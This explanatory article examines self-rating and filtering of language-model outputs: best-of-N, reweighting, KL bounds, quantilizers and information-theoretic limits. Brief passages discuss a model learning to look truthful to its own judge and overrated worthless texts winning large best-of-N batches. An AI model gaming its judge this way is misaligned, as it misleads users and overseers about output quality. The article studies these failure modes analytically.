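# Can a language model improve its outputs by judging them itself?

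## What is the proposal, and where did it come from?

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Such a model can answer a request and, when asked, rate an answer, including its own. The proposal is to use these ratings to get better answers from the model than it gives on a single try.

For example, a user could ask a model for ten short stories, then paste each one into a fresh conversation with the same model and ask for a rating from 1 to 10. If the ratings were 6, 7, 7, 8, 5, 7, 9, 6, 8 and 7, the user could keep the three stories rated 8 or higher and discard the other seven. No person or second model would be involved in judging the stories.

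The simplest thing the user can do with the three stories is show a reader the one rated 9. Sampling N answers to one prompt and keeping the highest-rated is called best-of-N. It doesn't change the model, and it takes N times the computation of writing one answer, plus the computation for the ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introduction to the later stages of training, Lambert counts sampling multiple responses as a form of inference-time scaling, which means getting better performance by using more computation when answering.

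The user can also train the model further on the kept stories, so that it writes similar stories more often, even without a filter. The trained model can then write and rate ten new stories, and the user can repeat the procedure in a loop.

The kept stories can instead go into the next prompt, with their ratings and a request for another story that deserves a 9. The model stays the same but has better examples to work from. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) use a similar prompting method. They supply a numerical score after each response, and the next prompt repeats the task along with the earlier responses and their scores.

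### What a language model does

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Robertson (2020), in *GPT3*, a set of slides on OpenAI's language model of that name, describes how these small predictions add up to a probability for a whole sentence through the chain rule. For a prompt x and an answer y made of n tokens:

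P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible answers to a given prompt. To write an answer, the computer draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why ten identical requests produce ten different stories. Without that variety, a filter would have nothing to choose from.

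The prompt is the text a model is given before it starts to write, and the context window is the limit on how much text it can take into account at once. Early ChatGPT had a window of about 3,000 words, according to *Upcoming Changes in Large Language Models*. Microsoft AI (2026) gives a figure of 256K tokens for MAI-Thinking-1, or about 190,000 English words at the usual three quarters of a word per token. Models can pick up a task from examples inside this window, without any change to the model. OpenAI's researchers called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. According to the paper, training to predict text gives the model a broad set of skills, and the examples in the prompt help it recognise or adapt to the task.

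Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which gives it what Microsoft AI calls "broad predictive competence and knowledge" without settling how it should behave. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, such as the three stories above. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. Under the proposal, the reward is the model's own rating of each attempt.

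### Ways for a model to judge its own text

"The model judges its own output" can mean several different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

One form of self-judgment is a self-rating, a score or verdict the model gives when asked a question such as "How good is this story, from 1 to 10?" or "Is this answer true?" The model in this role is called the judge. It can rate whatever the question names, such as plot, accuracy or politeness, and can write out its reasons before giving the rating.

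Another is likelihood, the probability P(y | x) that the model gives to its own text. The model computes it while writing, so no separate prompt is needed. But likelihood measures how expected a text is, not how good it is. For example, "I don't know" is a very likely reply to many questions, whether or not it is a good one.

The last is agreement. Someone asks the model the same question twenty times and keeps the answer that comes up most often. This works for sums and multiple-choice questions, where two attempts can arrive at the same answer, but not for short stories, because no two will match.

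The proposal concerns self-ratings. Likelihood and agreement are useful for comparison because both are easy to compute and neither requires the model to generate a rating. If self-ratings pick no better answers than a majority vote, there is little point in collecting them.

A self-rating is text, so it has a probability too. When a judge answers "7", it has also given some probability to 6 and 8, and a programmer can average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The result is a finer-grained self-rating, and it still does not measure how likely the story was.

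### Early versions of the idea

Language models first judged their own outputs by likelihood. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (January 2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google presented Meena, a chatbot that drew several candidate replies at each turn and kept the one to which it gave the highest probability. Human raters judged whether each reply was sensible and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the score was the average of the two percentages. The plain model scored 72%, the full version with a filtering mechanism and tuned sampling scored 79%, and people scored 86%. The seven-point gain combines the effects of the filter and the sampling settings, so it can't all be attributed to ranking by likelihood.

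The Meena paper also shows why the choice of criteria matters when judging replies. The researchers built a dummy program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Raters labelled 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot of the time, so a filter on sensibleness alone would have preferred the dummy. The dummy failed only on the second label, specificity, which none of its replies received.

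GPT-3 followed in mid-2020, and OpenAI's interface to it had a "best of" setting that, much like Meena, drew several completions and returned the most likely one. Users discussed why this should help when a program could just pick the most probable token at every step. They suggested that picking greedily soon makes the model repeat itself, whereas random drafts mostly avoid repetition, and ranking them can then find one that is both sensible and likely. Robertson compared the process to natural selection, with log-likelihood as the measure of fitness. In *Why would training GPT-3 on its own output improve it at all?*, a discussion from October 2021, one commenter described best-of sampling as a way to get better output from GPT-3 using only GPT-3.

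Stated verdicts also appeared in the same discussions. In one sketch from the GPT-3 period, the model answers a question, then predicts how an evaluator would mark the answer. If the predicted mark is "true", the question and answer go into a buffer. Once the buffer is large enough, its contents go into the prompt and the cycle starts again. This is already the loop with the short stories, in its third use.

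*Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (ryan_greenblatt, 2021) clearly describes the training version. It was posted on 23 October 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum with a large readership in AI safety. The post proposes asking a model questions, asking a "judge" copy of the same model whether the answers are truthful, and then training the answering model, probably by reinforcement learning, so that the judge labels its answers truthful more often. The background was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give true answers, which already used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to grade them. The new judge would not be fine-tuned for grading, and its verdicts would be used for training as well as evaluation. The attraction was that the method needs only a supply of questions, with no human labeling.

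ryan_greenblatt did not expect much from it. The guess was that truthfulness would improve little, and that the model might learn to adapt the style of its answers so as to look more truthful to itself. It was also unclear whether any gain would carry over to questions outside the training set. One suggested extension would give the judge relevant passages from a source such as Wikipedia, which would make the judge better informed than the writer (and would also bring in something from outside the model). In the comments under *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, a reader pointed out that reinforcement learning was unnecessary, since one could just fine-tune on the answers that the judge had accepted. Another had heard of similar experiments that did help, but had no citations, as much of the work was unpublished.

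### The speed and the ceiling

Seven months later, harsimony (2022), a pseudonymous writer on the same forum, asked how far such a loop could go. *Bootstrapping Language Models* describes a hypothetical model that writes prompts for short stories, writes stories from those prompts, trains on the stories, and repeats until it is very good at writing them. Selecting the good stories before training is optional, and most of the post is about what difference selection makes.

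Without it, harsimony expected the new stories to resemble those in the original training data at best. Training on them would make the model slightly better at writing stories in general and somewhat worse at unrelated tasks such as making lists, but the quality of the training material would stay about the same.

With selection, the speed of improvement depends on how often the model produces good stories. If one story in ten is good, a thousand good stories take about 10,000 drafts, and if one in ten thousand is good, they take ten million. The rate rises as the model improves, so each round takes fewer drafts, and harsimony therefore predicted accelerating returns at the start. The filter sets the limit. Once the filter can't separate very good stories from extremely good ones, improvement levels off. If people do the filtering, the limit is their ability to tell really good stories apart.

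The post reports no experiment, and it opens with a note that its writer is quite unsure of the conclusions. Gwern, a well-known writer on language models, replied that the filter may not be very important and that one should ask where new information comes from.

In reply, harsimony restated the point using the board game Go, with the opponent as the filter. A model that plays against random moves soon wins every game and then learns nothing more from the results. A beginner who plays a superhuman opponent loses every game and learns nothing either. To improve, the model needs an opponent that can separate slightly better play from slightly worse play at the model's current level. Likewise, a judge that gives every short story a 7 may be right on average but is useless as a filter, because its scores don't separate better stories from worse ones.

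### Ratings on request

harsimony left open who or what would do the filtering. By the end of 2022 GPT-3's users were getting numbers out of the model itself. jmilldotdev (2022), on Twitter, added "(Team rating: x/5)" to a list of business ideas in the prompt. GPT-3 continues patterns, so it went on to write new ideas and put a rating behind each. The ratings that it wrote out and the probability-weighted averages came from separate runs of the same prompt. Both put the same idea at the top and the same one at the bottom, and they differed somewhat in the middle.

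A less encouraging trial appeared around the same time in the thread *Is there some reason LLMs haven't seen broader use?*. A commenter had GPT-3 write three taglines for an ice cream shop, then asked it three times to list the advantages and disadvantages of each and rate it from 1 to 10. All nine ratings were 6 or 7, so a cut-off of 8 would have rejected every tagline. When the commenter asked instead for the best of the three, GPT-3 chose "A scoop of happiness" on one attempt and "The best ice cream in town!" on another. The commenter thought the taglines were not very distinct, which may explain these results.

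goodside (2023) met the same clustering in GPT-3.5 and proposed a fix. Scores on a scale to 100 snapped to round values and produced ties. In one example the model gave a probability of 0.7396 to a score of 50 and 0.1027 to a score of 60, with the remainder on other values. Reading off the top score gives 50. A weighted average over the five likeliest scores uses the rest of the information, and the two values above would by themselves give about 51.2, enough to break a tie with another text whose second choice was 40. All this concerns models far weaker than those of 2026, and it documents where the method came from more than what a judge can do now.

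### The argument in premises

None of these writers set the argument out in full. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. A model's answers to one prompt vary in quality, and some are better than its typical answer.
2. The model predicts text accurately, and ratings are text. After a story and the words "Rating out of 10:", it gives high probability to the number that a competent reader would write. (First assumption.)
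3. The model's context holds the question, the answer, and enough rated examples to show what the numbers mean. (Second assumption.)
4. Judging is easier than producing, so the model can recognise answers that are better than those it usually writes. (Third assumption.)
5. Therefore answers with high self-ratings are better, on average, than answers drawn at random.
6. Therefore showing those answers, training on them or putting them in the prompt gives better outputs than a single try.
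7. The improved model can run the procedure again and improve further.

Steps 5 and 6 can work even if the ratings are wrong quite often, as long as better answers tend to get higher ones. Step 7 is much more demanding, because the judge has to keep telling answers apart after the differences that are easy to spot are gone.

Some of the assumptions are better supported than others. One is that the model can predict ratings accurately. Adiwardana and colleagues found that versions of Meena that predicted text better also scored higher with human raters (R² = 0.93), but they tested the models' writing, not their ability to rate replies. The raters agreed with one another 76% of the time on whether a reply was sensible and 66% on whether it was specific, so a model could predict human ratings accurately and still reproduce much of their noise.

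Context length, a real obstacle in 2022, is now a small one. Ten rated stories of 1,000 words each would have needed more than three times early ChatGPT's context window, but they take up about a twentieth of MAI-Thinking-1's.

The remaining claim, that judging is easier than generating, rested mostly on intuition in the early discussions. *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* describes an early attempt to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers step by step. In the comments, the experimenter wrote that "critique seems much easier than generation" and was cautiously optimistic about having copies of the model check output. In the experiment itself, the experimenter did the checking, and caught the mistake when GPT-3 added 0 and 4 and got 5.

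## What does keeping only highly rated outputs do to the output distribution?

According to step 5 of the argument, answers with high self-ratings are better, on average, than answers drawn at random. How much better depends on the judge, and we can calculate it with a little probability theory.

### The filtered distribution

Suppose a model answers a prompt x, a judge rates the answer, and a filter keeps or discards it. A reader who sees only the kept answers sees samples from a new distribution. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on a new fact, gives it:

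p(y | x, kept) = p(y | x) × p(kept | x, y) / p(kept | x)

Here p(y | x) is the model's original output distribution, and p(kept | x, y) is the probability that the filter keeps y once the model has written it. This probability is 0 or 1 if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, and somewhere in between if the judge's rating is randomly sampled. The divisor p(kept | x) is the share of the model's answers that pass, which is the sum of p(y | x) × p(kept | x, y) over every y. It is the same for every answer and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

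Keeping only highly rated answers reweights the output distribution, which statisticians call conditioning on an answer having passed the filter. An answer becomes more probable if it passes more often than average, and less probable if it passes less often. If the judge passes every answer at the same rate, the distribution stays the same.

The filter multiplies each answer's original probability by p(kept | x, y)/p(kept | x), so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. A language model gives nearly every text at least a tiny probability, but the formula also limits how much a rare answer can gain. Since p(kept | x, y) can't exceed 1, the filter can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most 1/p(kept | x). If one answer in a hundred passes, the probability of a one-in-a-million story rises to at most one in ten thousand.

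### A worked example

Take 100 answers to one question, of which 20 are good, 10 are wrong but plausible, and 70 are plainly bad. The judge's verdict is a random draw. It passes a good answer with probability 80%, a plausible wrong one with probability 90%, and a plainly bad one with probability 20%. On average the filter then gives these numbers:

| Type of answer | Written | Pass rate | Kept | Share before | Share after |
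|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 | 80% | 16 | 20% | 41% |
| Wrong but plausible | 10 | 90% | 9 | 10% | 23% |
| Plainly bad | 70 | 20% | 14 | 70% | 36% |

Filtering roughly doubles the share of good answers, from 20% to 41%, even though the judge makes many mistakes. Nearly all of the gain comes from removing plainly bad answers, which make up 56 of the 61 discarded. But the share of plausible wrong answers grows by a factor of 2.3, compared with 2.05 for good answers, because the judge selects for plausibility and passes the plausible wrong answers slightly more often.

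Drawing more answers doesn't help with this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a user who draws N answers and picks one at random from those that the judge accepts. Let a be the probability that a single draw is both good and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. The user then ends up with a good answer with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

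In the example, a is 0.16 and s is 0.39. With one draw, the user gets a good answer 16% of the time, which is worse than having no filter, because the judge sometimes rejects a good answer when it is the only one. The figure rises to 38% with five draws and levels off at 41% by ten. Ten draws include at least one good answer 89% of the time, so the user usually has a good answer available but often submits a bad one.

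The ceiling a/s is the share of good answers among the accepted ones, and it does not depend on N. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the same point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about program tests that sometimes pass faulty code. Resampling can't lower the probability that a wrong answer passes these tests, so no amount of computation raises accuracy above the limit.

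Asking the judge several times about each answer can raise the ceiling if the judge's mistakes are independent from one verdict to the next. In the example, taking the majority of three verdicts raises the share of good answers to 51%, and this share approaches 67% as the number of verdicts grows. By then all the plainly bad answers are gone, but all ten plausible wrong ones remain because the judge usually approves them.

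If the judge instead repeats its first verdict every time, the extra verdicts add nothing. A majority vote can even lower the ceiling, which Iyengar shows happens whenever the vote multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

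### Keeping only the best of N

Best-of-N has no fixed pass mark. An answer wins if no other answer in the batch has a higher rating, so its chance depends on its rank among all the answers the model might write. Write F(y) for the probability that a single draw has a rating no higher than that of y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that its rating is strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if no two answers have the same rating, the winner is y with probability

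F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The first term is the probability that all N draws are rated no higher than y, and the second removes the cases in which all of them are rated lower than y. With N = 16, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of answers about 15% of the time, and from the bottom half about once in 65,000 times. Selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most N.

Researchers compare filters by measuring how far each one moves the output distribution from the original, usually with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A small KL suggests that the filtered answers still resemble what the model normally writes and that most of its other abilities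 are intact.

For best-of-N the KL is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 1.8 nats at N = 16. Many papers had used this expression as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and gave a small counterexample. If a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, best-of-N returns the worse one only when all N draws are the worse one. The distribution can't move further than settling on the better answer, so the KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression keeps growing with N. For short stories, where every single text is very improbable, the expression is close to exact. For "What is the capital of France?" it is much too high.

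The same paper bounds how often the highest-rated of N answers beats a fresh answer from the unfiltered model. Each of the N + 1 answers has the same chance of being rated highest, so without ties the fresh one wins once in N + 1 times on average. The win rate for the selected answer is then at most N/(N + 1), or 94% at N = 16, and ties lower it. A win here means only a higher rating from the same judge, so a judge that rated stories by their number of commas would also reach 94%, even if the chosen stories were no better.

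With a fixed pass mark, the user instead draws until an answer reaches the mark, which takes 1/p(kept | x) draws on average. If the judge's ratings are consistent, the KL is exactly ln(1/p(kept | x)). A mark that one answer in 16 reaches takes 16 draws on average, the same as best-of-16. It wins more often, at 97%, but moves further from the original distribution, at 2.8 nats. Each additional nat multiplies the average number of draws by e, or about 2.7. Tightening the mark from the top tenth to the top thousandth adds 4.6 nats and takes a hundred times as many draws per kept answer.

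### Reweighting instead of discarding

A filter can also treat ratings gradually. Exponential reweighting multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its rating r:

p*(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is again a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how much the ratings count. With β = 1, the probability of a story rated 9 grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 relative to a story rated 7, but with β = 10 the factor is only about 1.2. As β shrinks toward zero, all the probability moves to the highest-rated answers.

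One can get this distribution by keeping each answer with probability exp((r − 10)/β), where r is its rating on a scale up to 10. With β = 1, the user keeps every answer rated 10, an answer rated 9 with probability 37%, one rated 8 with probability 14%, and so on. Substituting this probability for p(kept | x, y) in Bayes' rule gives the formula above.

It is also what a common form of reinforcement learning aims at. Plain reinforcement learning looks for the distribution q with the highest average rating. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the solution is degenerate: the model should write its single highest-rated text every time. They stress that this happens even if the ratings are perfect, since nothing in the objective rewards variety. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original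 model p:

J(q) = (average rating under q) − β × KL(q, p)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the short proof that p* maximises this. Rearranging the definition of p* gives r = β ln(p*/p) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the rating in J, the terms with p cancel and leave

J(q) = β ln Z − β × KL(q, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is largest when the KL is zero, which happens only when q equals p*. So training with the penalty pulls the model toward its original distribution, reweighted by the ratings. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior belief and the rating as the evidence. They describe discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again as the simplest way to sample from such an updated distribution without training.

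The distribution described above is the target, and a trained model only approximates it. Every error in r also carries over into the reweighting. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a finding that explicit KL penalties increase the measured reward at a given distance from the original model, but not the true reward.

### How the judge's accuracy limits the gain

The table above sorts answers into three types, but the quality of short stories is more like a continuous scale. In a simple model, quality and rating are both normally distributed, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with correlation ρ between them. A perfect judge has ρ = 1, and a judge whose ratings are unrelated to quality has ρ = 0.

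On average, the highest of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by an amount that grows slowly with N. The page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives this amount as 0.56 standard deviations for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. For larger N, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 × ln ln N + 0.942)⁴. The result is 1.77 at N = 16 and 2.82 at N = 256, so sixteen times as many draws add about one standard deviation.

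These figures are for the rating. If rating and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, an answer rated z standard deviations above average has an expected quality ρz standard deviations above average. Best-of-16 therefore raises expected quality by about 1.77ρ standard deviations. With ρ = 0.5 the gain is 0.88, which a perfect judge would reach with three or four answers. Improving the judge usually raises quality far more than sampling more answers does. The judge with ρ = 0.5 would need about 3,000 answers to match a perfect judge's best-of-16.

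The winner's rating also overstates its quality. With ρ = 0.5, the winner is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in rating but only 0.88 in quality, because selection favours answers that were rated too high by chance as well as answers that are good. The story the user kept because it was rated 9 is probably somewhat worse than a 9.

### When the highest ratings mislead

In the bell-curve model, a larger N always makes the top-rated answer slightly better on average, as long as ρ is above zero. That answer is rarely the best in its batch, and the chance that it is falls toward 1/N as the batch grows. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes this with the phrase "the tails come apart".

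Real judges may not follow the model, and in a large enough batch the highest rating may be a mistake. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worthless text that the judge rates 10, say because it quotes rave reviews of itself, while the best honest answers get a 9. Such answers are too rare to change the overall correlation noticeably, but best-of-N picks one whenever the batch contains one. That happens 1.6% of the time with a batch of 16, 63% of the time with a batch of 1,000, and almost always with a batch of 5,000.

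For a judge with a limited set of scores, Iyengar proves that as the batch size N grows, the chance that the top-scoring answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers among those given the judge's highest score. If 50% of the answers scored 9 are correct but only 40% of those scored 10, a larger batch makes the result worse when it replaces a 9 with a 10. For large batches, the judge's accuracy at the very top of its scale therefore matters much more than its average accuracy.

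Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this into a general bound. They measure the judge's error ε² as the squared difference between rating and true quality, averaged over the answers that the model ordinarily writes. The judge may be a separate program or the model itself. They compare best-of-N with some better distribution of answers, for example the model restricted to its good answers, and use a number C for how far that distribution is from the original. If 20% of the answers are good, C is 5. If one in a thousand is good, C is 1,000. The shortfall of best-of-N in true quality is then, up to a constant factor, at most

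R × C × ln(R/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

where R is the top of the quality scale, and N must be large enough compared with C. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch more probably contains a good answer. It also contains the model's coverage: the less probability the model gives to good answers to begin with, the larger the batch has to be. The second term grows with N. Best-of-N can make a rare answer up to N times as probable, so errors on rare answers, which barely count in the average, can come to dominate.

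A rough example uses a quality scale from 0 to 1, with C = 5 and ε² = 0.001, and leaves out the logarithm and the constants. The sum is then smallest near N = 46. At N = 1,000 the second term alone equals 1, the full range of the scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and many judges will do better, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows with N. Users rarely know where the turning point is, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows how coverage and the judge's pattern of errors together determine the exact loss of a sampling method.

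Instead of best-of-N, Huang and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how far its rating exceeds a baseline, with zero weight below the baseline, and drawing one answer at random according to these weights. Because the weights grow linearly with the rating instead of exponentially, a rare, overrated answer can gain only a limited amount, however large N is. The method achieves the best possible guarantee in their setting, and the guarantee still holds when more answers are drawn. Exponential reweighting can miss this guarantee no matter how β is chosen.

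Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and their new method with small models and separately trained judges. In one test, Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four judges, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than a single try, while the new method was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest judge, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the new method 12.4%. Across tasks, many of the differences between the two methods were too small to be statistically reliable. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were simply right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well as any method can in that case.

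### A softer cut-off

An older proposal limits the damage from rare mistakes in a simpler way. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises work by its researcher Jessica Taylor on quantilizers. A quantilizer takes the actions of some ordinary source, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top 10%, or whatever fraction the designer chooses, whereas a maximiser picks the action with the highest score. The user who keeps three stories out of ten and shows a reader one of them at random is doing roughly this.

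Taylor proved that drawing from the top 10% of answers causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as drawing from the original source, and drawing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. This holds for any kind of harm or failure that the score leaves out. It follows from Bayes' rule, because a filter that keeps a tenth of the answers can make no answer more than ten times as probable. No other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

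Before filtering, one in a thousand outputs is a worthless text that the judge rates 10. Keeping the top 10% by rating raises the share of these texts to 1%, and keeping the top 1% raises it to 10%. Under best-of-5,000 it was more than 99%. In the bell-curve model, even the top-10% cut-off gives an average rating 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, almost the same as best-of-16. Tightening the cut-off to the top 1% raises the average to 2.67 but makes the rare mistakes ten times as common. At ρ = 0.5, that adds 0.46 standard deviations of quality, and whether the gain is worth the extra mistakes depends on how bad they are.

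MIRI notes that the guarantee is only as good as the original source and that quantilizers do poorly when the same choice comes up repeatedly, which matters for anyone running the filter in a loop. Quantilizers also don't prevent common mistakes. In the worked example, one answer in ten was wrong but plausible. A judge that rated those answers above all the others could fill the top 10% with them, and the guarantee would still hold.

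## Where can improvement come from if nothing new enters the loop?

Filtering moves probability between answers that the model could already write. The judge is the same model, so its ratings don't come from outside either. The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, seems to rule out any real gain from this kind of self-filtering.

The theorem concerns mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let W be the facts about the world, M a language model, and M′ the same model after training on its own highly rated answers. That training uses only M and some random numbers, and the random numbers have nothing to do with W. It follows that

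I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M)

The trained model can't contain more information about the world than the original did. Suppose the training data never mentioned who won a village election in 1987. The model can write a hundred names and rate each one, but the ratings have no connection with the result. Training on the highest-rated name only makes the model more confident in a guess. The user's prompts come from outside the loop, but they contain few of the answers.

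The usual reply is that mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so finding them adds no mutual information, but it still takes computation. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that a model can't create information it lacks. They describe self-improvement as a way to extract "hidden knowledge", which the model has but can't easily produce, so the gain comes from computation and not from data.

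*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity, a measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. The paper shows that computation can create information in this sense.

### French and Go

In a 2022 reply to harsimony, Gwern used two cases to show when thinking alone can help. The rules of Go are short, and a program that has them can play out any position to determine who wins. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, needs no new information because every fact about the game follows from the rules. A later program, MuZero, has to learn the rules first, but it can then practise against itself too. More computation keeps making such programs better, and Gwern saw no filter in the process that limits the improvement.

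A model can't work out the gender of a French noun by reasoning if it never got a hint of it in training. Yet OpenAI greatly improved a small GPT-3's French translations by training it on translations written by a large GPT-3. Gwern argued that these translations, which were of simple sentences, contained too little French to explain the gain.

Gwern argued that the small model could already translate but didn't reliably identify translation as the task. Say it translates a French sentence in 20% of its attempts and otherwise continues the text differently, perhaps with another French sentence. Training on translations raises the 20% to nearly 100%. The model then looks about five times as good at French, although it has learned no new words, and a second round of training can add almost nothing. Gwern called this "a trick that only works once". A few more rounds may bring small improvements,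 but they can't take the model beyond the best it could already do.

The same would hold for a model that answers each question twenty times and trains on the majority answer. A majority of 11 out of 20 doesn't make an answer true, but it can show which of the model's tendencies is more reliable. A better prompt can have a similar effect without any training, so a small model may have untapped abilities that people expect only from much larger ones. Gwern thought only experiments could show how much untapped ability a given model has. The French case is weaker evidence for a self-judging loop than it looks, since the translations came from a larger model.

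Gwern also disputed harsimony's claim that a beginner learns nothing by losing every game to a superhuman opponent. The losses themselves teach the beginner nothing, but each game shows about 80 excellent moves to copy. How much information a loop provides depends on what the learner can use, and a single number per answer provides very little.

### Recognising a good answer

In 2023, a commenter on *Planning in LLMs*, a post comparing AlphaGo with language models, asked where the improvement would come from if a language model trained only on another model's feedback. In Go, playing more games produces more data because the rules fully define the game. A language model that reasons at length and then trains on its conclusions gains no data about the world and only learns to reach its best answers faster. For example, a model that can multiply 17 by 24 in several written steps could learn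 to answer 408 at once.

Another commenter, faul_sname, agreed that the gain has a limit but saw no reason why the limit should be low. The example was teaching a model to recover from its own reasoning errors:

1. The model starts with a valid chain of reasoning and describes a mistake that someone could make in it.
2. It writes a version of the chain that contains the mistake.
3. It finds the first error in the faulty version and tries to recover from it.
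4. It compares the recovery with the valid chain and decides whether the example is good enough for training.

faul_sname expected this to work "as long as recognizing a good output is easier than generating a good output". The model must also produce good outputs some of the time. The example makes recognition especially easy, because the judge has a valid chain to compare with. Something has to establish that the chain is valid, and for many questions the model has no such reference.

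The commenter replied that these gains are real but stop after two or three rounds. Once a model has trained on the outputs it recognises as better, all its new outputs look equally good to it, so it has no basis for choosing among them. The commenter gave no measurements for this. To add a little new information, the commenter proposed that the model identify the uncertain premise that affects the most conclusions, ask a person about it, and train on the answer.

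### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues built a mathematical theory on the idea that recognising a good response is easier than producing one. Their self-reward function, r(x, y), scores a response y to a prompt x using only the original model. The score could be a rating the model outputs, a measure of its confidence, or the likelihood of the response. Sharpening is any process that shifts the model's probability toward responses with a higher self-reward. A fully sharpened model always gives the response that the original model scores highest.

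For their proofs they use the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the response:

r(x, y) = log p(y | x)

Scoring a given response this way is easy, because the model already computes the probability of each token. Finding the likeliest response is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and choosing the likeliest token at each step may miss the best one. Suppose a response has two tokens, each either a or b, with these probabilities:

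p(ab) = 0.4, p(ba) = 0.3, p(bb) = 0.3, p(aa) = 0

Greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at each step, starts with b because b has a total probability of 0.6. It then produces a response of probability 0.3 and never finds ab. Huang and colleagues show that finding the likeliest response is NP-hard in the worst case. A fast method that always found it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method, such as finding the shortest route through many cities that stays within a given length. This shows how a model could fail to readily find a response that it can score, though it doesn't imply that every prompt is hard.

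A user can search for high-scoring responses each time a prompt comes in, for example with best-of-N. Training can instead pay the cost of the search once, in one of two ways:

- **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on its own best-of-N responses to many prompts, chosen by self-reward.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model trains to raise its average self-reward, minus β times its KL from the original model.

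The optimum of the reinforcement-learning variant is the exponential reweighting from the previous section. With log-likelihood as the reward, exp(r/β) equals p(y | x)^(1/β), so the target distribution is proportional to

p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1/3, for example, each response's probability is raised to the fourth power, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely as that other response.

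### Coverage and exploration

A filter can only keep the likeliest response if the model happens to write it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y* | x)

Here y* is the most likely response, so 1/p(y* | x) is the average number of draws needed to get it. C averages this number over prompts, so hard prompts count heavily. If the most likely response has probability 1/2 on 99 prompts and 1/10,000 on one other, C is about 102.

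A model counts as sharpened when it gives more than half of its probability to the most likely response on all but a fraction ε of the prompts. More than half is enough because greedy decoding is then certain to find that response. Suppose a method can only sample responses and observe their likelihoods, and draws the same number of responses for every prompt. In the worst case, the total number of samples it needs grows at least in proportion to C/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The fine-tuning variant achieves this rate, with about C/ε responses per prompt. Drawing more responses for hard prompts and fewer for easy ones reduces the total from a rate of C/ε² to C/ε.

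The probability of any exact essay is tiny, so C is enormous. Huang and colleagues therefore also give versions of their theorems that require only a response with nearly the highest log-likelihood, which greatly weakens the coverage requirement.

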